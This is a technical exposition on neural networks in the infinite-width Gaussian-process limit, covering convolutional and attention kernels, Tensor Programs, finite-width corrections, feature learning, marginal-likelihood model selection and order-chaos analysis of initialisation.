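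However, a hidden layer leaves 1 − c almost unchanged for two inputs very close together, so the typical slope between neighbouring inputs is the same at every depth and the functions do not become flat. Because a deeper function has the same slopes but smaller differences between distant inputs, it has to turn more often, and it fluctuates over short distances around a roughly constant level.

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* notes that with ReLUs the correlations tend to 1 for every choice of σw² and σb². With tanh units, whether they do depends on the two variances, which is one reason to choose them with care. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this convergence. Bahri and colleagues show that these connections add a multiple of Kₗ₋₁ to the right-hand side of the recursion. If the input is added at full strength in the example above, the first layer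 raises the correlation of orthogonal inputs to only 0.159.

### Convolutional networks and weight sharing

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the patch around a location, with the same weights at every location, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. The number of channels corresponds to width. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, proved that the network tends to a Gaussian process as the numbers of channels in all hidden layers grow together.

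The kernel now has to keep track of locations. For a one-dimensional image and filters that cover 2k + 1 positions, the covariance between location α in image x and location α′ in image x′ is

Kₗ(x, α; x′, α′) = σb² + (σw²/(2k + 1)) Σᵦ E[φ(r(x, α + β)) φ(r(x′, α′ + β))]

where β runs from −k to k and r(x, α) is the pre-activation at location α in the layer below. If α = α′, every term on the right also compares a location with itself. Covariances between matching locations therefore never depend on covariances between different locations.

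What happens next depends on how the network gets from its last grid to an output. One common method flattens the grid and gives every channel and location its own output weight. Those weights are independent, so products from different locations contribute nothing on average. With D locations, the output kernel is

σb² + (σw²/D) Σ_α E[φ(r(x, α)) φ(r(x′, α))]

A locally connected network uses the same patches as a convolutional network but has separate weights at each location. The two networks have the same covariances between matching locations and differ only in those between different locations. The output kernel depends only on the covariances between matching locations, so both architectures have the same Gaussian process. Sharing weights across locations, the defining feature of a convolutional network, therefore has no effect on Bayesian predictions in this limit.

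Pooling restores the effect. A network with global average pooling averages each channel over all locations before applying the output weights, so its kernel includes every pair of locations:

σb² + (σw²/D²) Σ_α Σ_α′ E[φ(r(x, α)) φ(r(x′, α′))]

Two black images each have one bright dot, and the dots are too far apart for any unit to respond to both. In a ReLU network with no biases and no pooling, the outputs for the two images are uncorrelated, because at every location at least one of the images produces a zero. Adding pooling and edges that wrap around makes the outputs identical, because the average over locations doesn't depend on where the dot is.

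The pooled kernel requires a lot of computation. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 locations, so each pair of images requires about a million covariances, compared with 1,024 without pooling. Novak and colleagues instead estimated the kernel by drawing finite random networks and averaging products of their hidden-unit outputs. The variance of this estimate is inversely proportional to the number of networks times the number of channels.

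They also trained finite networks by gradient descent. In some settings, weight sharing gave a large improvement even without pooling, although networks with and without weight sharing then correspond to the same Gaussian process. Trained finite networks can therefore benefit from structure that the infinite-width prior lacks.

### One proof for many architectures

The simple conditioning argument does not work for a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weight matrix W at every step. The network's state after two steps already depends on W. Given that state, the entries of W are no longer independent Gaussians when the network multiplies by W again.

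Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, solved this problem for most standard architectures at once. He defined a small programming language with three operations on vectors of length n:

- multiplying a vector by a random matrix
- adding up vectors with fixed coefficients
- applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate.

A program can use the same matrix any number of times. The language can express fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. An extension that lets the nonlinear functions depend on averages over coordinates also covers layer normalisation and some forms of attention.

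If a program multiplies vectors h and h′ by two different random matrices, the corresponding coordinates of the products have covariance 0. If it uses the same matrix for both, the covariance is σw² times the expected product of matching coordinates of h and h′. Applying this rule to a fully connected network without biases gives the NNGP recursion.

Yang's main theorem concerns the average, over the n coordinates, of almost any function applied coordinate by coordinate to the program's vectors. As n grows, this average converges to the value it would have if the vectors' coordinates were Gaussian with the covariances above. The result still holds when W is reused, because each multiplication reveals how W acts in only one direction out of n. The kernel of the network's output is one of these averages, so it converges to a fixed value. The output weights are independent of everything else,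 so the output becomes Gaussian.

In a simulation, Yang fed two sentences, of seven and nine words, to random recurrent networks with 1,000 units, which produced one output after each word. The theory predicts that all 16 outputs are jointly Gaussian, and the final outputs of 100,000 random networks closely matched the predicted distribution. The outputs also depended on context. The output after "lazy" in one sentence was strongly correlated with the output after "dog" in the other because the preceding words were nearly the same, even though the vectors representing "lazy" and "dog" are not similar.

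Yang then compared simulated and theoretical kernels for four architectures, including a transformer, at widths n from 32 to 8,192. The error fell roughly as 1/√n. His language excludes networks that use both a matrix and its transpose to compute the output. He left those networks to a later paper.

### Attention

Attention, the central operation of transformers, is a case in which the kernel may never settle. For each item i in a sequence, an attention layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, using a different random matrix for each. The score pᵢⱼ is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, which standard transformers divide by √n. The softmax function turns the scores for item i into positive weights that add up to one,

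aᵢⱼ = exp(pᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(pᵢₘ)

and the result for item i is the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer usually has several of these heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines their results.

The dot product is a sum of n random terms with mean zero, so its standard deviation grows as √n. After division by √n, the scores vary by a similar amount from draw to draw at any width. All n coordinates of the result depend on the same few scores, so adding coordinates can't average out the randomness in the scores. A single random variance shared by all the output weights prevents a Gaussian limit for the same reason.

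*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) derives the limit for this scaling and a fixed number of heads. The scores tend to Gaussian variables that are independent of the values. Given the scores, the layer's outputs are Gaussian, but over all draws they follow a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian.

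Suppose one attention head acts on four items whose values are uncorrelated with variance 1. Given the scores, the variance of the output is the sum of the squared attention weights. If all four scores are 0, each weight is 1/4 and the variance is 0.25. If one score is 2 and the rest are 0, the weights are about 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the variance is 0.53.

In simulations with four items and two heads, Sakai and colleagues found that the output distribution approached their non-Gaussian limit as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. Their theorem covers one attention layer, and they leave networks with several such layers to future work.

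One of the two known ways to recover a Gaussian limit is to let the number of heads grow to infinity along with the width, as *Infinite attention* (2020) does. Each head has its own scores, so the effects of the scores average out across heads. Sakai and colleagues object that practical models have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than the dimension of their vectors.

The alternative, which Yang used, is to divide the dot products by n instead of √n. The scores then become deterministic. When queries and keys come from independent matrices, every score tends to 0, so all the attention weights become equal. The layer then averages the values without making the comparisons between items that attention is meant to make. A standard attention layer with a fixed number of heads does not tend to a Gaussian process, although Yang's abstract includes attention among the architectures that do.

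### How fast the limit arrives

Yang's theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, proved one in July 2026 that also holds for networks that reuse their weights. They measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one pairs draws of the finite network with draws from the limit as closely as possible, and then takes the typical distance that remains within a pair. For a network with hidden widths n₁, …, nₖ, the result is

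distance ≤ c (1/√n₁ + … + 1/√nₖ)

With widths of 1,000, 1,000 and 100, the sum in brackets is 0.163, of which the narrow layer contributes 0.1. Making every layer four times as wide halves the bound.

The proof assumes independent Gaussian weights and nonlinear functions with bounded slopes, a stricter condition than Yang's. The architecture and the inputs must stay fixed as the widths grow. The constant c depends on both the architecture and the inputs, and the theorem proves that c exists but does not give its value.

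For attention, Agazzi and colleagues need two further conditions. The scores must be scaled by 1/n, since the usual 1/√n scaling leaves them random and would require a different proof. The Gaussian variables in the limit must also be non-degenerate, meaning that none is an exact linear combination of the others. A sequence containing the same input vector twice violates this condition, because the two copies have identical queries.

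The bound is an upper limit on the error, and some networks converge faster. Agazzi and colleagues note that for deep fully connected networks, Trevisan had already proved a rate of 1/n, where n is the width of the narrowest layer.

### What the limit implies at a given width

The theorems guarantee that networks get arbitrarily close to their limit as their width grows, but without a value for c, we can't use them to show that 512 units per layer are enough for a particular network.

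Deeper networks must be wider to approximate their limiting Gaussian process equally well. Matthews and colleagues compared 2,000 random ReLU networks with 2,000 draws from the limiting process at ten four-dimensional inputs. The difference shrank as the networks widened, but at a given width it was larger for deeper networks. One can calculate part of this effect exactly in the earlier example with σw² = 2 and no biases. With 100 units per layer, the excess kurtosis of the output at a single input, which is 0 for a Gaussian, is 0.15 with one hidden layer, 0.47 with three and 1.9 with ten. Finite-width corrections account for such effects, which vanish at any fixed depth as the width goes to infinity.

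Even so, fairly narrow networks can be close enough to the Gaussian process for some purposes. Matthews and colleagues ran long Markov chains to compute the Bayesian predictions of networks with three hidden layers of 50 units, and compared them with those of the Gaussian process. The two agreed closely on five of six small data sets but differed on the sixth, which concerned yacht hull resistance and had the most input variables.

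A Gaussian process that describes typical random networks well may still give badly wrong probabilities for the rare functions that fit a realistic training set. Suppose the probability of any event under the finite network differs from its probability under the Gaussian process by at most one in a million. Typical draws from the two are then practically indistinguishable, but a function with probability 10⁻²⁰ under one could be billions of times more likely under the other.

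## Finite width and the loss of feature learning

A finite network's outputs have heavier tails than the Gaussian limit, especially if the network is deep. Exact Bayesian inference in the limit also involves no feature learning, because an infinitely wide network fits data without changing its hidden representations. Widening a network therefore brings its outputs closer to Gaussian but reduces feature learning.

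### The tails of a deep ReLU network

Take a ReLU network with σw² = 2, no biases and L hidden layers of n units each, and consider its output at one nonzero input. If we hold the layers below fixed, the pre-activations r₁, …, rₙ in hidden layer ℓ are independent Gaussians with a common variance qₗ₋₁. The pre-activations in the layer above then have variance

qₗ = (2/n) Σⱼ max(rⱼ, 0)²

Write each rⱼ as √qₗ₋₁ gⱼ, where gⱼ is a standard Gaussian. A ReLU multiplies its output by any positive factor that multiplies its input, so

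qₗ = qₗ₋₁ Aₗ, with Aₗ = (2/n) Σⱼ max(gⱼ, 0)²

The quantity max(g, 0)² has mean 1/2 and mean square 3/2, so its variance is 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. The factor Aₗ therefore has mean 1 and variance (4/n²) × n × 5/4 = 5/n. Factors from different layers are independent, because the gⱼ are standard Gaussians regardless of the values in earlier layers.

Given the hidden layers, the output f is Gaussian with variance q_L, and the fourth moment of a Gaussian with variance q is 3q². Averaging over the hidden layers gives

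E[f²] = q₀

E[f⁴] = 3 E[q_L²] = 3q₀² (1 + 5/n)ᴸ

excess kurtosis = E[f⁴]/E[f²]² − 3 = 3[(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1]

If 5L/n is small, this is approximately 15L/n.

| Hidden layers L | Width n | L/n | Excess kurtosis | Approximation 15L/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 31 | 7.5 |
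| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 33 | 7.5 |

The ratio of depth to width determines how close the output is to Gaussian. A network with 50 layers of 5,000 units each is about as close to Gaussian as one with a single layer of 100 units.

An excess kurtosis of 31 means that random networks of the same shape behave very differently from one another. The logarithm of q_L is a sum of L independent terms, so it is roughly Gaussian, with variance near 5L/n. With 50 layers of 100 units, q_L is less than a third of its mean in more than half of networks, and more than ten times its mean in about one in eighty.

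If the layers have different widths, Bahri and colleagues replace L/n with the sum 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L, which they call the effective depth. One layer of 10 units adds as much to it as ten layers of 100. The number 5 depends on the type of unit. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida calculate that it becomes 2 for linear units and 2/3 for tanh units in deep networks. These figures assume weight variances that keep signals from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth.

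### Expanding in powers of 1/n

Physicists often start from a simple system they can solve exactly and add a series of corrections. Roberts and Yaida treat neural networks this way, with the infinite-width limit as the simple system and 1/n as the small quantity:

p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/n + p₂(f)/n² + …

For one output at initialisation, the first correction multiplies the Gaussian density by

1 + (κ/24)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3)

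where κ is the excess kurtosis and z is the output in standard deviations. With one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, κ is 0.15. The correction raises the density at zero by about 2%, but it doubles the density at four standard deviations.

The relative size of successive terms depends on the depth-to-width ratio L/n. As this ratio goes to zero, the Gaussian limit is enough. If it is small but not zero, the first correction describes the network accurately. If it is much larger than one, draws vary so much that the expansion fails, and Roberts and Yaida consider such networks too deep to be useful. Skip connections allow a larger ratio. Most practical networks have a small ratio, so Roberts and Yaida expect the first correction to describe them well.

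### Why the limit learns no features

Let H stand for the outputs of the last hidden layer at all the training inputs. Bayes' theorem gives

p(H | y) = p(y | H) p(H) / p(y)

Given H, the targets y are Gaussian, and their covariance matrix depends on H only through averages of products of hidden-unit outputs. At infinite width, these averages are the same in every draw, so p(y | H) equals p(y) and the two cancel in Bayes' rule. The posterior over the hidden layer, p(H | y), therefore equals the prior, p(H). Roberts and Yaida give this argument and conclude that it holds for every hidden layer and any set of observations.

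The network still fits the data by adjusting its output weights. These weights are tiny but numerous, so small changes to them can add up to the right outputs while the hidden units remain random. The similarity between two inputs' representations in the last hidden layer is therefore fixed at initialisation.

Suppose the correct label depends on only one of a thousand input variables. A standard kernel gives all thousand equal importance, and the data can't change that. One can give each input an adjustable scale, chosen by marginal likelihood, as Williams and Rasmussen did for the robot arm. But this adapts the kernel only in ways that someone chose in advance, whereas a network might learn a useful combination of inputs that nobody had thought of.

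In a 1998 introduction to Gaussian processes, David MacKay asked whether the field had discarded something valuable by replacing neural networks with Gaussian processes. Enthusiasts in the 1980s had expected networks to discover features in data, whereas a Gaussian process only smooths it. MacKay thought there was some truth both in the view that networks had been oversold and in the view that smoothing had been underestimated. He believed smoothing could solve many practical problems but would not discover features.

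### Heavy-tailed weights

Neal had already proposed a remedy that keeps the infinite width but changes the distribution of the weights. If we add N independent draws from a symmetric stable distribution with index α (0 < α ≤ 2) and multiply the sum by N^(−1/α), the result has the same distribution as a single draw. The Gaussian is the case α = 2, where the factor is the familiar 1/√N, and the Cauchy distribution is the case α = 1. For any α below 2, the variance is infinite, but output weights drawn from the stable distribution and scaled by N^(−1/α), where N is the number of hidden units, still give a well-defined, non-Gaussian limit.

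Some hidden units remain important in the infinite-width limit when the output weights are Cauchy. If the network has N hidden units and the weights have scale parameter 1/N, each weight has a probability of about 2/(πNt) of exceeding t in absolute value. The expected number that do is therefore about 2/(πt), whatever the network's width. For t = 0.1, this is about six. With Gaussian weights of variance 1/N, the expected number above 0.1 is 32 for 100 hidden units, 1.6 for 1,000 and practically zero for 10,000.

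A unit with a large output weight has a visible effect on the function, so the data carry information about what that unit should compute. Neal describes such units as hidden features that the network can find from the data. The outputs are still independent under this prior, but they can share features if the prior is changed so that the weights leaving the same hidden unit tend to be large together.

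Conditioning a Gaussian process requires only covariances, but these don't exist when the variance is infinite, so predictions are hard to compute. One workaround is to draw a random variance for each weight and then draw the weight from a Gaussian with that variance. If we fix all these variances and the input weights, the function is again a Gaussian process. But we must then average over the variances and over the input weights of every important unit, which is the kind of high-dimensional integral that the Gaussian limit had removed. Neal knows of no feasible way to do inference directly with the limiting process, and remarks that "actual networks might be useful after all".

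Another option is to keep some layers finite while the others become infinitely wide. Fortuin (2021) notes in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* that such networks recover the ability to learn features. The kernel above a finite layer still varies between random draws of the weights, so conditioning on the data can give some kernels more weight than others.

### Letting the data grow with the width

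Finite networks with ordinary Gaussian weights do learn features, but the effect of a few examples is small. Take one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, one training example and a prior variance of 1 for the output. If the target is 2, the expansion of Roberts and Yaida implies that the average squared output of the hidden units rises by

½ × (5/n) × (2² − 1) = 7.5%

With 10,000 units, the change is only 0.075%. In a deeper network, the change one layer further back is smaller still, of order 1/n².

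This shift also connects the network's outputs. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 would raise the variance of the predicted rainfall by the same 7.5%. Roberts and Yaida compare this effect to Hebbian learning, the idea from neuroscience that cells active together become associated.

With more examples, the hidden layer changes in a direction that depends on the targets. The calculation is simplest for linear units, which output their pre-activation unchanged. Let K now be the prior covariance matrix of the outputs at m training inputs, and suppose the targets are noise-free. To first order in 1/n, the posterior average of the hidden layer's kernel is

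K + (yyᵀ − K)/n

The entries of yyᵀ are products of pairs of targets, so inputs whose targets have the same sign become more similar in the hidden layer, and inputs whose targets have opposite signs become less similar. Each pair's similarity changes by about 1/n, but the changes across m examples reinforce one another and have a combined effect of order m/n. This effect can therefore remain in a limit where the data set and the width grow together, although it vanishes if the data set stays fixed as the width grows.

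For the same linear network, one can calculate the effect without an expansion by fixing the output weights instead of the hidden layer. Let q be the sum of the squared output weights, which has mean 1 under the prior. Given q, the network's outputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix qK, so the finite network is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different scales. Define s = yᵀK⁻¹y/m, which is about 1 if the targets are as large as the prior expects. Multiplying the prior density of q by the likelihood and finding the peak gives, for large n,

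q² − (1 − m/n)q − (m/n)s = 0

Suppose s = 4. With 10 examples and 1,000 hidden units, the solution is q = 1.03, so the data hardly affect the scale. With 1,000 examples, the solution is q = 2.

Although the hidden representation has adapted to the targets, the predictive mean is the same as that of the fixed Gaussian process. Without noise, this mean is kᵀK⁻¹y, and multiplying both k and K by q leaves it unchanged. Only the predictive variance changes, and it doubles when q = 2.

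Depth strengthens the effect. Hanin and Zlokapa (2023) found in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* that the posterior of a wide linear network depends on the number of hidden layers times the number of examples, divided by the width. Depth affects the posterior even though a linear network of any depth can represent only linear functions.

In *A Statistical Mechanics Framework for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2023), Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues extended this kind of calculation to nonlinear units. They assume that, for fixed output weights, the network's outputs remain nearly Gaussian even when the number of inputs is comparable to the width. With one hidden layer and one output, conditioning on the data then multiplies the kernel by a single number, much as q does above. The assumption rules out cases where a few hidden units pick out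 a feature and dominate the output.

### Kernels that adapt to the data

A kernel can also adapt at infinite width with a fixed number of examples if the output weights are much smaller than usual, with variance 1/n² instead of 1/n. A typical random network then has outputs of size 1/√n, so fitting a target of ordinary size requires the hidden units to change together. With noise-free targets, such a change raises the likelihood by a factor exponential in n, but its prior probability is also exponentially small in n, so neither effect dominates as n grows.

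The linear network again gives a simple example. For one training input with K = 1 and target y, let q be n times the sum of the squared output weights, so that its prior mean is again 1. The posterior peak satisfies

q² − q − y² = 0

If y² = 2, then q = 2 at any large width. With the usual scaling, one example would have no effect on q in the infinite-width limit. If the targets are noisy, the noise variance must also shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep this balance. Maximal-update scaling, a rule for training networks by gradient descent, also makes the output weights small so that features can change at large width.

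In *Adaptive Kernel Predictors from Feature-Learning Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) worked out this limit for nonlinear Bayesian networks. The result is still a kernel method, but each layer's kernel depends on the training targets, and solving an optimisation problem gives all the kernels together. The theory assumes infinite width and a likelihood that becomes sharper in proportion to the width. On benchmark data sets, the adapted kernels had lower test error than the fixed ones.

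In *From Kernels to Features*, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of theory, using methods from statistical mechanics to describe networks with output weights ranging from the usual scale to small. With small output weights, finding the most probable kernel is enough, while the usual scaling requires further corrections. They found that adapting the kernel is equivalent to rescaling it for the average output of a linear network. But a single scale cannot describe how the hidden representation changes in particular directions, and in nonlinear networks these changes can affect the predictions.

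Feature learning can be much stronger when there are about as many examples as parameters. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Statistical Physics of Deep Learning*, with hidden layers whose width is proportional to the number of inputs. A random network generates the targets, and the Bayesian learner is given that network's architecture and parameter prior. With enough data, the learner's hidden units specialise, each coming to match a unit in the random network, starting in the layers nearest the input. The theory also predicts that training algorithms can get stuck at worse solutions, so the features that exact inference would find may be hard to reach in practice.

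These results show that feature learning disappears when the width grows while the data set, the depth and the usual scaling of the weights stay fixed, and not because of width alone. But the theories rely on idealised data, particular scalings or approximations from physics, and none is as simple as the exact formulas for a Gaussian process.

### When the limit is close enough

The Gaussian limit is useful despite its lack of feature learning because it is exact and computable. Bahri and colleagues note that in some settings, kernels from infinite networks also predict as well as the corresponding finite networks or better. Matthews and colleagues found that even the fairly narrow networks they tested mostly agreed with the Gaussian limit.

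Wide networks can stay close to a fixed kernel during gradient training too. This kernel, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output at another. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, predicted that over a fixed training time the kernel changes by an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the network's width. An earlier bound had allowed changes of order 1/√n.

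Dyer and Gur-Ari predicted that a quantity governing the kernel's initial rate of change should shrink as n⁻¹, where n is the network's width. They tested this on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, averaging over 1,000 initialisations at each width. The fitted exponents were −0.98 for linear units, −1.03 for ReLUs and −1.01 for tanh. The prediction rests on a general scaling rule that is still a conjecture, though they proved it for linear networks and some special nonlinear cases.

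Fortuin adds that a support vector machine using a network's tangent kernel can outperform the network itself when data are scarce. A fixed kernel is at less of a disadvantage when there are too few examples to learn good features from.

A large step size can break this approximation even in a wide network. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel on the training data at initialisation. Bahri and colleagues report that below a step size of about 2/λ, the kernel's change vanishes as the network widens. Between this step size and an upper limit, which is near 4/λ for some networks, the error first rises and then falls, and the kernel's change does not vanish. Training diverges above the upper limit.

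A small ratio of depth to width therefore does not guarantee that the limit describes a trained or Bayesian network well. In the linear example, the data's influence on q depends on m/n, so a network with 1,000 hidden units may be nearly Gaussian before training, yet 50,000 examples may still change q substantially. This influence also depends on s. When s = 1, the solution is q = 1 for any number of examples, because the targets already match the scale expected under the prior.

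## Choosing weight scales, widths and architectures from the prior

Practitioners choose a network's architecture and the scales of its initial weights before training it. If the prior over functions is a belief, good settings make functions like the true one probable. If it is only a by-product of initialisation, the usual aim is to keep signals at a reasonable size as they pass through the layers, so that training can start. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these two views and finds that how much the initial scale affects the trained network depends on the whole training procedure.

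### Learning the input-weight scales

Neal's prior on the input-weight scale lets the data determine how wiggly the function should be. In the earlier error-function example, even two noiseless observations, at inputs 0 and 1, help distinguish an input-weight standard deviation of 1 from one of 5. The marginal likelihood is 2.1 times higher for the smaller scale if the observed values are 1 and 1, and 25 times higher for the larger scale if they are 1 and −1. With equal prior probabilities, the larger scale has a posterior probability of 33% in the first case and 96% in the second.

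When there are many inputs, some may matter more than others. Neal therefore gives each input its own scale, a method called automatic relevance determination. The weight from input i to hidden unit j has the prior

uᵢⱼ ~ Gaussian(0, σᵢ²)

1/σᵢ² ~ gamma distribution with mean 1/σ∗²

1/σ∗² ~ another gamma distribution

If σᵢ is small, all the weights from input i are small and the network almost ignores that input. Because the inputs share the scale σ∗, if most of them turn out to have small weights, the prior for the rest shifts towards small weights too. The Markov chain updates the weights with the scales held fixed, and then the scales with the weights held fixed.

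Neal applied this to a data set with 1,776 features of molecules, to predict whether a molecule produces a biological response. The features fall into six groups with different properties, so he gave each group its own relevance scale, as well as each feature within a group. The network had 17,457 parameters and was trained on 3,000 examples, and the full run took ten hours on one graphics processor. In theory this approach needs no validation set, but Neal considers it prudent to hold out some data anyway.

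### Choosing scales by marginal likelihood

Averaging over the scales requires a Markov chain. Picking the scales with the highest marginal likelihood, as Williams and Rasmussen did for the robot arm, takes less computation. The same method could set σw² and σb² for a deep network's NNGP. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* notes that the NNGP kernel is a differentiable function of these variances, so they could be tuned by gradient ascent on the marginal likelihood. In its experiments, however, the paper chose them by validation accuracy.

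Maximising the marginal likelihood is the standard way to choose a Gaussian process's kernel settings. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) report in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that it works much better than cross-validation. But it can overfit if there are enough settings to adjust. They used a small neural network as a Gaussian process's mean function and trained the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted the training points closely but made confident, wrong predictions elsewhere. The complexity penalty, ½ log det C, depends only on the kernel, so it did not constrain the mean.

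### When the marginal likelihood fails to predict test error

The log marginal likelihood is a sum of predictions made one data point at a time:

log p(D) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Test error depends on how well the model predicts after it has seen all the training data. The log marginal likelihood is a sum over successive predictions that gives equal weight to the first few, which depend almost entirely on the prior.

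Suppose we estimate the mean of a Gaussian from 100 observations with variance 1, using a very wide prior centred on zero. Making the prior's standard deviation ten times larger divides the marginal likelihood by about ten, because the prior spreads its probability over ten times the range. The predictions barely change, since the 100 observations determine the mean. In a model with a thousand such parameters, the same change would divide the marginal likelihood by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

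Lotfi and colleagues found a case where this effect selects the worse model. They generated 100 data points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, with typically smaller coefficients at higher frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three, giving every coefficient a prior variance of 1. The nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. It predicted better from about 50 data points onward, yet the marginal likelihood favoured the smaller model until there were 297. A prior that favours small coefficients at high frequencies removed the problem. The marginal likelihood had correctly scored the original prior as a poor one, but a model with a poor prior can still predict better after training.

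Neural networks add a second difficulty, because their marginal likelihood has to be approximated. The usual choice is MacKay's Gaussian (Laplace) approximation, which captures only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues used it to rank 25 convolutional and residual networks (networks with skip connections) on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test data. With wider priors the correlation became negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. It became positive again when they used marginal likelihood to choose a separate prior scale for each layer, but stayed negative among the convolutional networks when they used it to choose one scale for the whole network.

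In small networks, a more accurate calculation gives better results. Javid, Handley and colleagues (2020), in *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks*, used nested sampling, which explores the whole posterior without assuming that it is Gaussian. They tested 49 combinations of architecture, hidden unit and prior on 506 Boston housing records, using networks with at most 156 parameters. Combinations with a higher marginal likelihood generally had a lower test error. For any architecture, learning the prior scales from the data raised the marginal likelihood and lowered the test error. This supports MacKay's original finding without his Gaussian approximation, but some runs took 12 hours even with networks this small.

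Lotfi and colleagues propose keeping only the terms of the sum for predictions made after the model has seen most of the data. This conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors, except in the largest convolutional networks, which were overconfident. It is much closer to ordinary validation, so it loses some of the marginal likelihood's appeal. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, questions how well the conditional marginal likelihood applies to deep learning.

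The method remains uncommon for large networks. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) describes it as underused despite being well known for decades, and attributes part of the problem to approximations that select models unreliably.

The marginal likelihood is more dependable for comparing data sets than for comparing networks. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) reviews a bound on test error that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis computed from Gaussian process marginal likelihoods. The bound rises when some training labels are wrong, and it ranks three standard image data sets correctly by difficulty. But it depends only on the prior and the data, so it can't show whether one training method will generalise better than another.

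### Ranking architectures without training them

One can also judge a prior by the accuracy of its predictions. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search*, did this for about 423,000 image-classification architectures. For each one, they estimated the NNGP kernel from a few randomly initialised networks, as Novak and colleagues had done, and used it to predict the labels of validation images. They scored each architecture by the accuracy of these predictions, without any gradient training.

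The scores ranked the architectures about as well as training them for 4 or 12 passes through the data did, with less than a tenth of the computation. They were most useful for discarding weak candidates. Removing the 70% with the lowest scores before a search based on short training runs did not worsen its results, but removing 90% was no better than removing architectures at random.

The method was poor at finding the best architectures. Park and colleagues scored 10,000 architectures designed for mobile phones on ImageNet, a much harder image data set, and trained the ten with the highest scores. The best of these was less accurate than the best of ten chosen at random. Almost all the candidates were already good, so there were few weak ones to filter out. On the first data set, the score also underrated architectures with few skip connections, which start slowly but improve a lot with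 long training. An NNGP does not capture this later improvement.

Other scores computed at initialisation have similar limits. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single score reliably beats the parameter count across both collections of architectures that differ in size and collections that differ in how their layers connect. They combined several scores, then corrected the ranking using short training runs on a sample of architectures, which took about 1% of the compute of full training. On the collection where only size varied, the combined scores beat the parameter count only after the information from training was added.

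### Order, chaos and the critical line

An engineer who only wants stable signals doesn't need labels or a marginal likelihood. The kernel recursion shows what happens to the size of one input's signal and to the similarity between two inputs. If q is the variance of the pre-activations for one input, then

qₗ = σb² + σw² E[φ(√qₗ₋₁ g)²]

where g is a standard Gaussian. This is the variance map. For tanh and other bounded units, q quickly settles at a fixed value q∗.

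Once it has settled, let r and r′ be a unit's pre-activations for two inputs, with correlation cₗ₋₁. The correlation in the next layer is

cₗ = (σb² + σw² E[φ(r) φ(r′)]) / q∗

Identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 never changes. To find out what happens to inputs that are almost identical, note that r − r′ has mean square 2q∗(1 − cₗ₋₁). A hidden unit multiplies this small difference by its slope φ′, and the next layer's weights multiply the mean square by σw². The result is

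1 − cₗ ≈ χ (1 − cₗ₋₁), with χ = σw² E[φ′(√q∗ g)²]

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime. Differences between inputs shrink exponentially with depth, and eventually every input gives the same output. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic regime, where nearby inputs move apart until all pairs of different inputs have the same correlation, below 1. The values of σw² and σb² for which χ = 1 form the critical line. On this line, correlations still approach 1, but much more slowly than exponentially.

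The error-function units of the arcsine kernel have exact formulas for both maps. With σb² = 0.1, they give:

| σw² | χ | Regime | Limiting correlation between different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Ordered | 1 |
| 1.55 | 1 | Critical | 1, approached slowly |
| 2.5 | 1.23 | Chaotic | 0.44 |

In the first row, only about 1% of a small difference, measured by 1 − c, remains after 20 layers.

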